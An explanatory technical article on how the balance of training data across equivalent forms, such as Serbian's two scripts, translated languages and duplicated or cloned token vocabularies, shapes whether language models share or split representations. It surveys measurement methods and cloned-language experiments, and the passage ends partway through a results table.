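# How training-data balance across equivalent forms shapes whether language models unify or split concepts

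## Equivalent forms, training-data balance, and how sharing is measured

Serbian has two alphabets, and its readers use both. "The child is reading a book" is *Dete čita knjigu* in Latin letters and *Дете чита књигу* in Cyrillic. A fixed rule converts each spelling into the other, so the two sentences have exactly the same content. They are equivalent forms, meaning different written encodings of the same content. An English sentence and its French translation are equivalent forms in a looser sense, and so are a Hindi message in its native script and the same message typed in Latin letters.

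Large language models learn by predicting text, and much of their training material appears in more than one such form. Depending on the data, a model may come to process the forms through shared internal mechanisms or learn the same words, facts and behaviours separately for each. If it learns them separately, users may find that a fact it learned in one script is missing in the other, or that a trained behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, does not carry over.

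### What the model receives

A language model receives text as numbers. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. *Dete čita knjigu* might become 812, 4407, 95, 3310, and the Cyrillic version 20716, 18254, 30091, 19002 (the numbers are invented). Nothing in these numbers shows that 3310 and 19002 are parts of the same word. Even letters that look alike, such as the first *e* in *Dete* and in *Дете*, have different character codes. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) reports that the tokeniser of Google's Gemma models gives the two Serbian scripts no tokens in common, although it splits them into nearly the same number of pieces.

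The model holds a vector, or row of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. This vector is called the token's embedding, and its values start out random. A stack of layers revises the vectors, each layer adding information from earlier positions in the text, and the vector at any given layer is a representation of the token or passage. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the embeddings and all the model's other parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Two common measures of progress are the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of that probability, and perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Lower values are better for both.

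This objective has no term that rewards similar representations for equivalent forms. If a model represents *knjigu* and *књигу* similarly, either the similarity helped prediction or training happened to produce it.

### Unifying, splitting, and what splitting costs

A model unifies two forms to the extent that it processes them through shared representations, and splits them to the extent that it uses separate ones. The degree of sharing can vary within a single model. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained small models on facts about invented people in two synthetic languages. In one of those models, birth and death years transferred perfectly from one language to the other, while cities did not.

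Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, describe how splitting increases the data a model needs. If a form makes up a share ε of the training data and the model learns nothing about it from the rest, the model may need 1/ε times as much text in total to learn that form equally well, or ten times as much for a form with a tenth of the data. To measure the loss of efficiency, they encoded the same English data with eight separate sets of token numbers. A model with 41.9 million parameters then took five times as many training steps to reach a chosen loss as it did with a single set.

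Splitting also uses up capacity, since the parameters must hold the same structure more than once. Howe and Wingate tested this with two sets of token numbers. Learning in the first set fell behind that of a single-form model when the second set carried English or Russian text, but kept pace when the second set carried random tokens, which have no structure to store.

Some knowledge transfers poorly between languages. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) found that reading a fact in one language helped a small English–Arabic model about a hundredth as much as reading it in the language of the test. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) similarly found that when an English model was trained further on Persian, only a small fraction of its English knowledge transferred to Persian. Gaber and colleagues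 add that later training for consistent answers cannot recover the capacity and computation already used to store a fact twice.

### Four things that "balance" can mean

Discussions of balanced training data run together several properties that can vary separately. A collection of 1,000 Serbian documents is enough to show them.

The **form ratio** is the share of text in each form. For example, 900 documents in Latin script and 100 in Cyrillic give a ratio of 90/10. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) varied this ratio in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*.

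**Content balance** is how evenly topics, facts or behaviours are spread across the forms. If the 500 Latin documents are all recipes and the 500 Cyrillic ones are all court rulings, the form ratio is even but the content balance is very poor. Blum and colleagues varied content balance while keeping the language split equal. They added new events to a dataset, placing them either in the language where a given year or city was rarer or in the language where it was already more common.

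**Mixing within a text** is called code-switching. The switch can come between words, as in *Dete čita књигу*, which changes script at the last word, or between sentences. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, made both kinds by having a language model translate some words, or roughly half the sentences, in ordinary documents. A collection split 50/50 between two scripts may keep each document in one script or use both in every document.

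The **amount of paired text** is how much content appears in both forms, as when 100 of the Latin-script documents also exist in Cyrillic. Howe and Wingate placed the two versions one after the other in a single training sequence. Blum and colleagues stated the same fact in both languages, but in separate training examples.

One change to the data can easily alter several of these at once. For example, adding Cyrillic copies of 100 Latin recipes to the collection increases the paired text, moves the form ratio from 500/500 to 500/600, and puts recipes into a script that had none. If the model then shares more between the scripts, any of these three changes could be the cause.

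### Comparing representations

The simplest measure is cosine similarity. For two vectors *u* and *v*,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The vectors may be the embeddings of two equivalent tokens or the averaged representations of two whole sentences. A high value alone means little, because vectors in language models tend to point in a narrow range of directions, so unrelated sentences can score high too. The measure therefore needs a baseline, which Blum and colleagues include in the formula for their unification score. A flat cosine similarity can also mislead. In one of Howe and Wingate's six-form models, a stronger penalty on large parameters cut the loss sharply, yet the cosine similarity between forms at a middle layer showed no clear trend.

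Retrieval asks whether the matching sentence is the nearest one. Take *n* sentences in both forms and let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between sentence *i* in the first form and sentence *j* in the second. von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, use the score

$$\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[S_{ii}>\max_{j\neq i}\{S_{ij},S_{ji}\}\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the true match is more similar than every wrong candidate in both directions, and 0 otherwise, so μ is the fraction of sentences matched correctly in both directions. Crowding does less harm here because only the order of the similarities matters. However, some vectors lie close to almost all others and appear as false nearest neighbours. Rooryck and colleagues correct for these "hubs" in a closely related score, precision@1, which they compute on 997 sentences.

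Retrieval accuracy counts a true match only if it ranks first. A match ranked second out of 997 scores the same as one ranked nine-hundredth, so weak correspondence can look like none. It is therefore useful to report the median rank of the true match as well. Results also depend on the layer. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) shows that similarity between languages rises from the early to the middle layers and falls in the last ones, as representations become language-specific again. When von Rad and colleagues gave a language a larger share of the vocabulary, retrieval improved mainly in the first nine of 16 layers. An earlier study that looked only at the output layer reported no effect.

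Jaccard overlap compares sets of features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few directions, or features, out of many thousands. Let $F(s)$ be the set of features whose activation on sentence *s* exceeds a threshold. For two sentences,

$$J(s,s')=\frac{|F(s)\cap F(s')|}{|F(s)\cup F(s')|}$$

Suppose each of two sentences activates 100 features and 73 of them are the same. The union holds 100 + 100 − 73 = 127 features, so J = 73/127, or about 0.57. The index is therefore lower than the share of features in common. For sets of equal size, that share is 2J/(1+J). *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.73 for Serbian sentences in their two scripts, which would correspond to about 84 shared features in every 100.

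Real sets are smaller than in this example. Karne chose autoencoders that average roughly 10 to 20 active features, so a single feature can noticeably change the score. Two sets of 15 score 0.58 if they share 11 features and 0.67 if they share 12. Unrelated sentences also overlap. In Karne's earlier study, the overlap between unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts was about 0.42 in the smallest Gemma model and 0.21 in the largest, so a raw value of 0.5 would be much closer to the level for unrelated sentences in the smallest model. The index also does not measure how strongly a feature fires. Because it describes the whole set, it can be high even when the one feature a researcher cares about is not shared.

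### Measuring whether learning carries over

The measures so far look inside the model. Token efficiency looks at how well it predicts. Schäfer and colleagues define it for a form A as

$$\mathrm{TEff}_A=\frac{\mathrm{MLTE}_A}{t_A}$$

where $t_A$ is the number of tokens the mixed model read in form A, and $\mathrm{MLTE}_A$ is the number that a model trained on form A alone would need for the same perplexity. If a model read 120 million Cyrillic tokens and predicts Cyrillic as well as a Cyrillic-only model trained on 240 million, its token efficiency is 2. Above 1, the other form helped; below 1, it got in the way.

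The ceiling on token efficiency depends on the form ratio. If every token in either form taught the model equally well, $\mathrm{MLTE}_A$ would equal the size of the whole training set, and token efficiency would be one divided by form A's share, which is 2 in a 50/50 mixture and 10 for the rarer form in a 90/10 mixture. The same value at two different ratios can therefore reflect very different degrees of sharing. A value below 1 doesn't rule out sharing, because competition for capacity can outweigh its benefit.

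Von Rad and colleagues compare losses directly instead. They train a single-form model and a mixed model on the same number of tokens in the form under test, then compute $(L_{\mathrm{mono}}-L_{\mathrm{bi}})/L_{\mathrm{mono}}$. This ratio is defined even when the mixed model never reaches the single-form model's loss.

Either way, the result is an average over all kinds of text, and a gain may come from grammar or style. The English–Arabic model of Gaber and colleagues had slightly better perplexity than a model trained on one language's half of the data, although almost no facts crossed between the languages. To measure facts separately, Gaber and colleagues planted 2,048 invented ones in the training text (one concerns a company that sells silver-plated bicycles). Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted accuracy on test questions in language A to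 the two counts:

$$\mathrm{acc}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{CL}_{B\to A}=100\times\frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}$$

A score of 100 means reading a fact in B helps as much as reading it in A, and 0 means reading it in B doesn't help at all. The straight-line fit is crude because accuracy rises steeply with the first exposures and then levels off. Noise can also push the estimate slightly below zero.

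The same kind of ratio works for any behaviour trained only in form A. It is the improvement in form B divided by the improvement in form A. Suppose safety training in Latin script raises the refusal rate on harmful requests from 20% to 90% in Latin and from 20% to 55% in Cyrillic. The ratio is 35/70, so half of the training effect carried over. Testing only in form A would miss the shortfall. Blum and colleagues' models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language of training, but between 40% and 100% in the other language.

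A behavioural test does not show what caused its result. A model may do badly in Cyrillic because it understands Cyrillic poorly, or do well because its training data included Cyrillic examples of the behaviour. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* addresses the second problem by altering the training data to remove the other ways a model could reach a correct answer.

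### Similar representations need not be used alike

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, distinguish two properties that are often both called "shared". Representations are similar when they have the same neighbourhoods, meaning that sentences close together in one language have translations that are close together in the other. They are aligned when the same information also lies along the same directions. Two copies of a street map, one rotated by ninety degrees, are similar but not aligned, because all the distances match but moving up the page leads to different places. To test for alignment, Doshi and colleagues fit a simple readout to the representations of one language and apply it, unchanged, to the other.

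They also found similar geometry in two models trained separately, each on one language. Those models have no parameters in common, so neither can affect what the other learns. A high score for geometric similarity can therefore occur without any sharing.

The same thing can happen inside a single model. When Gaber and colleagues trained on two copies of English with separate token numbers (a cloned language), the two sets of embeddings had much the same structure, but equivalent tokens did not line up and facts learned in one copy did not carry over to the other. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar result in arithmetic, where models trained on addition alone developed a common structure for two languages but matched individual numbers between them at near-chance rates.

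Better alignment does not guarantee better transfer either. Von Rad and colleagues trained 39 one-billion-parameter models, varying only the tokeniser. As the partner language's share of the vocabulary grew, the layer at which at least 90% of English and German sentences were correctly matched moved from the fourteenth to the eleventh. Transfer, measured by loss, barely changed. Averaged over the language pairs, the result for every tokeniser was within half a percentage point of the overall mean.

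They then ran a causal test. For a given fact they switched off the 100 neurons most responsible for it in the source language and recorded the damage to the answer in the target language, $d_{\mathrm{cross}}$. They did the same with the target language's own neurons, $d_{\mathrm{own}}$, and from each figure they subtracted the damage done by the neurons of an unrelated fact:

$$\mathrm{CTR}=\frac{d_{\mathrm{cross}}-b_{\mathrm{cross}}}{d_{\mathrm{own}}-b_{\mathrm{own}}}$$

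For English and Arabic, this ratio rose from 0.10 with the least generous tokeniser to 0.33 with the most generous. So the model stored facts in more of the same places, but its loss relative to a single-language model's stayed about the same, which is why researchers need to specify what they expect to transfer when they make claims about transfer.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses another causal test, activation patching, which inserts a representation from one model into another and checks whether the second model's output changes accordingly. Feature overlap does not provide causal evidence, as Karne acknowledges in the Serbian work. Correspondence scores can also reflect how well the measurement method works. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), probes of a direction shared across 17 languages grew less accurate with linguistic distance, but in four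 of the languages they performed at chance to begin with, so the apparent decline in sharing could just as well be a decline in measurement accuracy.

Similarity is still informative. Across Blum and colleagues' small models, the unification score correlated at 0.97 with recall in the other language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) examined in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and found that similarity between two languages' representations predicted transfer considerably better than the languages' linguistic resemblance did. The strength of that relation varied by task and model.

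## What shared contexts can and cannot explain

The oldest explanation for why a model might represent *knjigu* and *књигу* alike is that they appear in similar contexts. If two spellings occur around the same words, a learner that relies only on surrounding words has no basis for distinguishing them.

The linguist Zellig Harris, in *Distributional Structure* (1954), defined the distribution of a linguistic element as the sum of all its environments, meaning the other elements it occurs with and their positions. The distributional hypothesis grew from this idea. Lenci and Sahlgren's textbook *Distributional Semantics* states the hypothesis as the claim that how similar two words are in meaning is a function of how similar their contexts are. Harris was more cautious, holding that the structures of form and meaning resemble each other but don't match one to one.

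Equivalent forms can have the same meaning but appear in very different contexts. If every document keeps to one script, *knjigu* appears next to *čita* and *књигу* next to *чита*, so *knjigu* and *књигу* share almost no neighbouring tokens even though they are the same word.

### From contexts to vectors

The role of context can be calculated in word2vec, a 2013 program that learns word vectors from neighbouring words. Its best-known training method keeps two vectors for each vocabulary item, **w** for its use as a word and **c** for its use as a neighbour of other words. For every pair of neighbours in the text, training raises the dot product **w**·**c** and lowers the dot products of the same **w** with the **c** vectors of *k* randomly drawn items.

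In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where these dot products end up. Write #(w,c) for the number of times a word and a context occur together, #(w) and #(c) for their separate counts, |D| for the total number of pairs, and *x* for the dot product. The part of the training objective that concerns one pair is

$$\ell(x)=\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

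The first term comes from real pairs and the second from random ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives #(w,c)·σ(−x) = k·#(w)#(c)/|D|·σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals eˣ, the best value is

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the context. It is the logarithm of how often they occur together divided by how often they would by chance. It is zero when these two frequencies are equal, and positive when the word and context occur together more often than by chance. Word2vec therefore factorises a table of PMI values, with a row for each word and a column for each context, into two much narrower tables of vectors.

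The factorisation is only approximate, because the derivation assumes each dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires very many dimensions. When Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia with *k* = 1, its objective was 31% away from the optimum with 100 dimensions and 7% away with 1,000.

Words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, so researchers commonly set all negative values to zero, which gives positive PMI. Levy and Goldberg found that a table with this change still came within 0.0001% of the optimum. Its rows can be used directly as word vectors, and they show how a learner that relied only on co-occurrence would represent two equivalent forms.

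### A toy language with two forms

Take a language with only two sentences, *cat purrs* and *dog barks*, which are equally common. Half of the nouns are in form A and half in form B. The verb normally takes the same form as its noun, but with probability *m* it takes the other one.

Cat-A makes up a quarter of all nouns and purrs-A a quarter of all verbs, so by chance they would meet in 1/16 of sentences. They actually meet in (1−m)/4 of them, which gives a PMI of ln 4(1−m). Cat-A and purrs-B meet in m/4 of sentences, which gives ln 4m. Call these two values *a* and *b*, and set either to zero if it is negative. With the columns in the order purrs-A, purrs-B, barks-A, barks-B, the row for cat-A is (a, b, 0, 0) and the row for cat-B is (b, a, 0, 0). Their cosine similarity is

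$$\cos(\text{cat-A},\text{cat-B})=\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

| Chance that the verb switches form (*m*) | Same-form value (*a*) | Cross-form value (*b*) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |

The vectors for the two spellings of *cat* show no similarity until the verb switches form more than a quarter of the time, and then they converge quickly. Similarity falls again past *m* = 0.5 and returns to zero at *m* = 1, where the verb always takes the opposite form. So the vectors match when the noun's form doesn't help predict the verb's form, not simply when the verb switches often.

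The threshold of a quarter should not be applied to real languages, because it depends on the tiny vocabulary, in which cat-A would appear with purrs-B fairly often by chance. With *K* equally common sentences instead of two, the values become ln 2K(1−m) and ln 2Km, and the threshold drops to 1/(2K). With 1,000 sentences, a switch in one case out of a hundred gives a cosine of about 0.68. This probably overstates the effect of rare switches, since PMI is known to exaggerate rare pairings, but it suggests that a modest amount of mixing could make the two forms' vectors much more similar.

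If the two forms never mix, the rows for cat-A and cat-B each have a single non-zero entry, whatever each form's share of the text. When form A has a share *r*, the entry for cat-A is ln(2/r), in the purrs-A column, and the entry for cat-B is ln(2/(1−r)), in the purrs-B column. At 50/50 both entries are 1.39, and at 90/10 they are 0.80 and 3.00. Because the entries are in different columns, the cosine between the rows is zero at every ratio.

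At the opposite extreme, each word takes form A with probability *r* regardless of its neighbour. Every entry for *cat* then equals ln 2, and the cosine is 1 at every ratio. The ratio affects the cosine only between these extremes. If the verb switches in 30% of cases, for example, changing the ratio from 50/50 to 90/10 raises the cosine from 0.34 to 0.60.

Most real text in two scripts or two languages stays in one form for a whole document, which puts it near the unmixed end. If only co-occurrence mattered, the form ratio would have no effect on similarity in such text. If the ratio does affect a model trained on unmixed text, the effect has to come from parameters that both forms use. A transformer processes every token with the same stack of layers, whereas word2vec has only separate vectors for each item. The cloned-language experiments of Schäfer and colleagues fit this reasoning, because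 making the shares less equal did not bring word2vec's embeddings closer together.

The two forms can share some tokens, called anchors. Serbian texts in either script, for example, use the same digits and commas. A comma that follows every word at the same rate has a PMI of zero with all of them, so it does not raise the cosine between the two spellings of *cat* in the toy example. If a shared token is specific to cats, such as a numeral 9 that sometimes occurs with both spellings but never with *dog*, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.2, however rarely the token appears. Anchors should therefore help to the extent that they are informative, and the most frequent ones are often the least informative.

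### Two copies of every token

A transformer predicts from hundreds of preceding tokens and could in principle ignore everything the toy case depends on. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested a transformer in almost exactly the *m* = 0.5 condition. They gave each of the 16,000 tokens in a vocabulary a twin with its own ID. For every token in the training text, they chose between the twins at random with equal probability, so a three-token phrase could reach the model in eight different encodings. The model had 85 million non-embedding parameters and was trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books.

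A model with twins has to predict which twin was randomly chosen as well as the word, which would make an ordinary comparison of perplexities unfair. Schäfer and colleagues therefore added the two twins' probabilities together before scoring. The model reached a perplexity of 22.7, against 21.9 for a model with the normal vocabulary. A normal model reached 22.6 with 85% of the data and 25.3 with half of it, so the twins raised the amount of data needed by about 17%. If the model had learned nothing about one twin from the other, it should have done at least as badly as the normal model with half the data. The increase was about the same for a model roughly three times as large.

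The embeddings of twins had an average cosine similarity of around 0.8, with higher values for frequent tokens. Both twins start from random vectors. Training moves them towards the same place because they occur in the same contexts, though a rare token gets few updates. Word2vec brought the twins even closer together on the same data, so the effect does not require transformer layers.

The cloned-language experiments used the same model size and the same amount of English text, but a coin toss set the form of each whole sequence, and the similarity was 0.02. Both experiments split the text 50/50 between two copies of the vocabulary. The toy case predicts a similarity of 1 when the form is chosen token by token and 0 when it is chosen text by text, and the measured values are fairly close. We can therefore infer very little from an even form ratio unless we also know how finely the forms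 are interleaved.

Schäfer and colleagues also tried unfair coins. Twins became less similar as the split became more uneven, because the rarer twin occurred less often and not because of the ratio itself. The rarer twin appears in the right contexts, but too few times. This agrees with the toy case, where independent choices produce identical rows at any ratio.

They then tested whether new learning carries over from one twin to the other. They fine-tuned the model on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, using only one twin of each pair, and evaluated it on the other. Accuracy was 0.71 with either set of twins, compared with 0.72 for the model with a normal vocabulary. They froze the embeddings during fine-tuning, which favours transfer, because training would otherwise have moved the vectors of one twin but not the other. Still, the trained behaviour transferred completely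 between forms, even though nothing in the model's training had explicitly marked them as equivalent.

The remaining drop in performance was mostly on rare tokens. In another model, Schäfer and colleagues duplicated only half of the vocabulary and measured surprisal, the loss on a single token. Surprisal rose by 0.018 for duplicated tokens and by 0.012 for the others. A model that counted word sequences would predict duplicated tokens as well as before, because the counts of the two copies add up to the original count. But a transformer has to learn a separate output vector for each copy, from half as many examples. Duplicates in the preceding text also did some harm, but the effect was clear only for duplicates among the last 16 tokens before the prediction.

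### Why *now* and *Now* are not twins

Ordinary vocabularies contain many near duplicates. A tokeniser typically has separate entries for *now* and *Now*, and for a word with and without a leading space. Schäfer and colleagues found that merging all variants that differ only in spacing, capitalisation or a plural *s* would shrink the vocabularies of several models by between 35% (Llama 1 and 2) and 46% (Claude 2.1), with GPT-4 at 43%.

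Two papers from 2026 still find this duplication. *SPARSEUP*, a paper on search systems, describes encoders that spread the word *Paris* over four entries, so a query can miss a document that capitalizes or spaces the word differently. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister looked up the 10,000 most frequent English words in an OpenAI vocabulary. It stores 3,784 of them whole, in an average of 4.2 variants each. Sometimes the variants of a word are split into different numbers of tokens. For example, *together* is one token after a space but two tokens, *to* and *gether*, without the space.

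If near duplicates behaved like the artificial twins, merging them would save data. Schäfer and colleagues estimated a possible gain of up to 10% for a vocabulary with 40% duplicates, and roughly 5% for their own smaller vocabulary, which was 29% redundant. But when they merged the near duplicates, the models got worse. Merging one type of variant at a time hurt the models about as much as removing 5–10% of the training data. Merging all three types raised perplexity from 20.99 to 22.08, more than removing a tenth of the data did.

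The reason is that the choice between real variants carries information, whereas a coin toss carries none. Let $w_{<t}$ be the tokens so far, $c_{<t}$ the same tokens after merging, and $c_t$ the next merged token. Merging increases the uncertainty about what comes next by

$$H(c_t\mid c_{<t})-H(c_t\mid w_{<t})=I(w_{<t};c_t\mid c_{<t})$$

The right-hand side is the information about the next token that the original spellings give and the merged ones don't. It is zero for the artificial twins but positive for *now* and *Now*, because a capital letter shows that a sentence has probably just begun. Once merging has removed this information, training cannot recover it.

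Spacing can change a token's meaning even more. The token *he* with a space before it is a pronoun, while *he* without a space may be the end of *breathe*. Schäfer and colleagues inspected 100 random pairs that differed only in a space and judged 53 to be highly similar in meaning. About half of the rest had clearly different uses, and the others were fragments too short to judge. The embeddings reflect this partial overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 for natural variants.

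Serbian's two scripts are nearly the opposite case. The forms *knjigu* and *књигу* are closer to identical in content than *now* and *Now* are, but their contexts differ much more, because *now* and *Now* appear in the same documents, among the same words. Neither case can therefore be used to predict how far a model will unify the two forms in the other.

Variants are also related more regularly than a cosine of 0.4 suggests. In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) averaged the differences between the embeddings of capitalised and lower-case words to get a single "capitalisation" vector. They added it to the embeddings of lower-case words in a Llama 3 model and had the model put the result into words. The output was the intended capitalised word in 80% of cases, and in 89% when they read the vector from the model's early layers. Plurals did better still, while derived words such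 as *walkable* mostly failed. A model can thus represent two variants as one shared meaning plus a consistent offset, which falls between complete unification and complete splitting.

This suggests merging the variants and supplying the lost information separately. Schäfer and colleagues tried this by adding a learned vector to the input wherever merging had changed a token, with one vector for each type of variant, such as capitalisation. This repaired most of the damage from merging. When only one type was merged, the model did about as well as the ordinary one but never better, and when all three were merged, it did slightly worse. One vector per type is presumably too crude, since the same vector has to cover both the difference between *he* and the end of *breathe* and the difference between *wide* after a space and *wide* after a bracket, which have little in common.

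Land and Meister had more success with a tokeniser that marks the beginning and end of each word with a special symbol instead of attaching the preceding space. *Wide* then has the same encoding after a space as after a bracket, while the *he* in *breathe*, which has a word boundary only on its right, stays distinct from the pronoun. In their models of 298 million parameters, this lowered bits per byte, a measure of loss that can be compared across tokenisers, by 0.4–1% in English and 1–1.7% in Russian. So some of the duplication in ordinary vocabularies does make models' predictions worse, and a tokeniser can avoid this by merging only the variants that are interchangeable.

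It is uncertain how much of the gain comes from removing duplicates, because the markers also tell the model where words begin and end, and Land and Meister could not fully separate the two effects. Their results for Korean cast doubt on the benefit of removing duplicates. Entries that differ only by a space made up 39% of its ordinary vocabulary, the largest share among the six languages they examined, but removing them brought no improvement.

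## Unequal shares: experiments with cloned languages

A transformer processes both forms with the same layers, so their ratio in the training data could affect whether they share representations, even when no document mixes them. This is hard to test with real languages, because French and English differ in grammar, vocabulary and subject matter as well as in their share of the data. Researchers therefore create an artificial second language that differs from the first only in its token IDs.

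### How to clone a language

The cloned language is ordinary English text with every token number shifted. If a tokeniser with a vocabulary of 16,000 turns *The child is reading a book* into 51, 2204, 37, 918, 22, 1406 (invented numbers), the clone adds 16,000 to each, giving 16051, 18204, 16037, 16918, 16022, 17406. The model's vocabulary doubles to 32,000, and each new entry gets its own random starting embedding. During training, the model reads each sequence in either the original numbers or the shifted ones, chosen at random. Equal probabilities produce a 50/50 ratio, and probabilities of 90% and 10% produce 90/10.

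Each sequence appears only once and in only one clone, so the data contain no paired text and no text that mixes clones. The model can't use the constant gap of 16,000 between token numbers to match tokens across clones, because it uses a token's number only to look up its embedding. The coin flip doesn't depend on what a sequence is about, so content is also balanced across the clones.

Transfer between cloned languages sets a rough upper bound on transfer between real ones. Whatever a model can carry over from English to French should carry over at least as easily between two copies of English, which have the same grammar and meanings. A model that doesn't share concepts between clones is therefore unlikely to share them between real languages with separate vocabularies. Even if it does share them between clones, it may not do so between real languages.

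The bound rests on plausibility rather than proof, and it covers only forms without anchors. In 7-billion-parameter models, Gaber and colleagues measured a fact-transfer score of 5.9 out of 100 between English and Arabic but −1.5 between two copies of English. The English–Arabic model used one tokeniser for both languages, so digits, punctuation and stray Latin-script names could have acted as anchors. Noise may also explain part of the gap.

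### What the first clones showed about anchors and capacity

The method comes from research on BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) created "Fake-English" by shifting the code of every character in English text by a large constant. They trained BERT on two languages, fine-tuned it in one on an entailment task (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither), and tested it in the other. A model fine-tuned in Fake-English scored 78.0% in Fake-English and 77.5% in English.

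K and colleagues also paired Fake-English with Spanish, Hindi and Russian, which removed every word fragment these languages share with English. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.4 points, so they concluded that shared fragments contribute little. Model depth had a larger effect. With the parameter count held near 136 million, the gap between Fake-English and Russian shrank from 21.6 points with one layer to 11.3 with 24.

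Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, shifted token numbers instead of characters, as later studies do. They trained tiny BERT models on the New Testament, with the full text in both clones, and suspected that three features of BERT still tied the clones together:

- special tokens, such as the one that marks a hidden word;
- position embeddings, the vectors that encode a token's place in the sequence;
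- BERT's training procedure, which replaces some hidden words with random tokens from either clone.

The ordinary model scored 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 for matching words and sentences across the clones. Giving each clone its own position embeddings lowered this to 0.30, while removing either of the other two ties barely changed it. Removing all three lowered it to 0.12. A model far too large for its small corpus scored 0.58 with the ties and 0.00 without them. Dufter and Schütze's explanation is that a small model has no room for two copies of the same structure, so training pushes it towards sharing. Matching was also better when the clones contained the same text. When each clone held a different half of the New Testament, the score dropped from 0.70 to 0.25, though those models fitted their data less well overall.

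Anchors matter much more in models that predict the next token. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained such models on English and one of six other languages, renumbering tokens to control how many the two languages shared. After the models were fine-tuned on entailment in English, their accuracy in Spanish was 74.6% with the natural overlap and 42.7% with none. In Arabic it was 61.3% with the overlap and 32.9% without, which is no better than guessing among three answers. When the researchers kept only the half of the shared tokens whose meanings matched best, accuracy in Arabic was 61.1%. With only the other half, it was 49.4%, even though those tokens are far more common in text.

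Gaber and colleagues measured how many anchors two copies of English need before facts transfer between them. Sharing the most frequent 0.1% of the vocabulary had no effect, but sharing 0.5% gave a transfer score of 43, and sharing 2%, which makes up half of all running text, gave 60. Sharing 8% gave 67, but sharing a less frequent 8% gave only 52. So common tokens make good anchors. This is consistent with the toy language, where a comma after every word had no effect, because common words such as *of* and *the* carry much more information about their neighbours than such a comma does.

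The shared tokens also have to mean the same thing in both copies. In one run, the two copies used the same 65,536 token numbers, but the numbers were shuffled so that a number stood for different words in each copy. The score was −2.6, the same as with separate vocabularies.

### Changing the ratio

In their work on language imbalance, Schäfer and colleagues varied the shares of the clones, which none of the studies above set out to do. They used the same model size (85 million parameters) and the same 1.2 billion tokens of English as the duplicate-token experiments. The clones had no anchors.

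At a 50/50 split, the model trained on 600 million tokens from each clone and reached a perplexity of 26.1 on both. A model trained on only one clone's 600 million tokens reached 25.3. Token efficiency was therefore 0.89, and two separate models would have done better than the joint one. But two models together have twice as many parameters, so some of this shortfall comes from competition for capacity.

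At a 90/10 split, the dominant clone did about as well as it would have alone. The rare clone had a perplexity of 32.8 and a token efficiency of 2.08, so its 120 million tokens had the effect of about 250 million. It still performed worse in absolute terms than at 50/50, where it had five times as much text.

The ceiling on token efficiency rises as a form gets rarer, so 0.89 and 2.08 aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison asks how much one token in the other clones was worth, measured in tokens of the clone under test. If the clone's share is *r* and each outside token is worth *v*, then

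$$\mathrm{TEff}=1+v\,\frac{1-r}{r},\qquad v=(\mathrm{TEff}-1)\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

With complete sharing and no interference, *v* would be 1. The last column below gives the formula's values for the results of Schäfer and colleagues.

| Mixture | Clone under test | Its tokens | Perplexity | Token efficiency | Value of an outside token (*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | either | 600M | 26.1 | 0.89 | −0.11 |
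| 90/10 | dominant | 1,080M | 22.5 | 1.00 | about 0 |
| 90/10 | rare | 120M | 32.8 | 2.08 | 0.12 |
| Ten equal clones | any | 120M | 35.6 | 1.68 | 0.08 |
| Ten clones, one with half the text | dominant | 600M | 24.6 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| Ten clones, one with half the text | rare | 67M | 33.4 | 3.56 | 0.15 |

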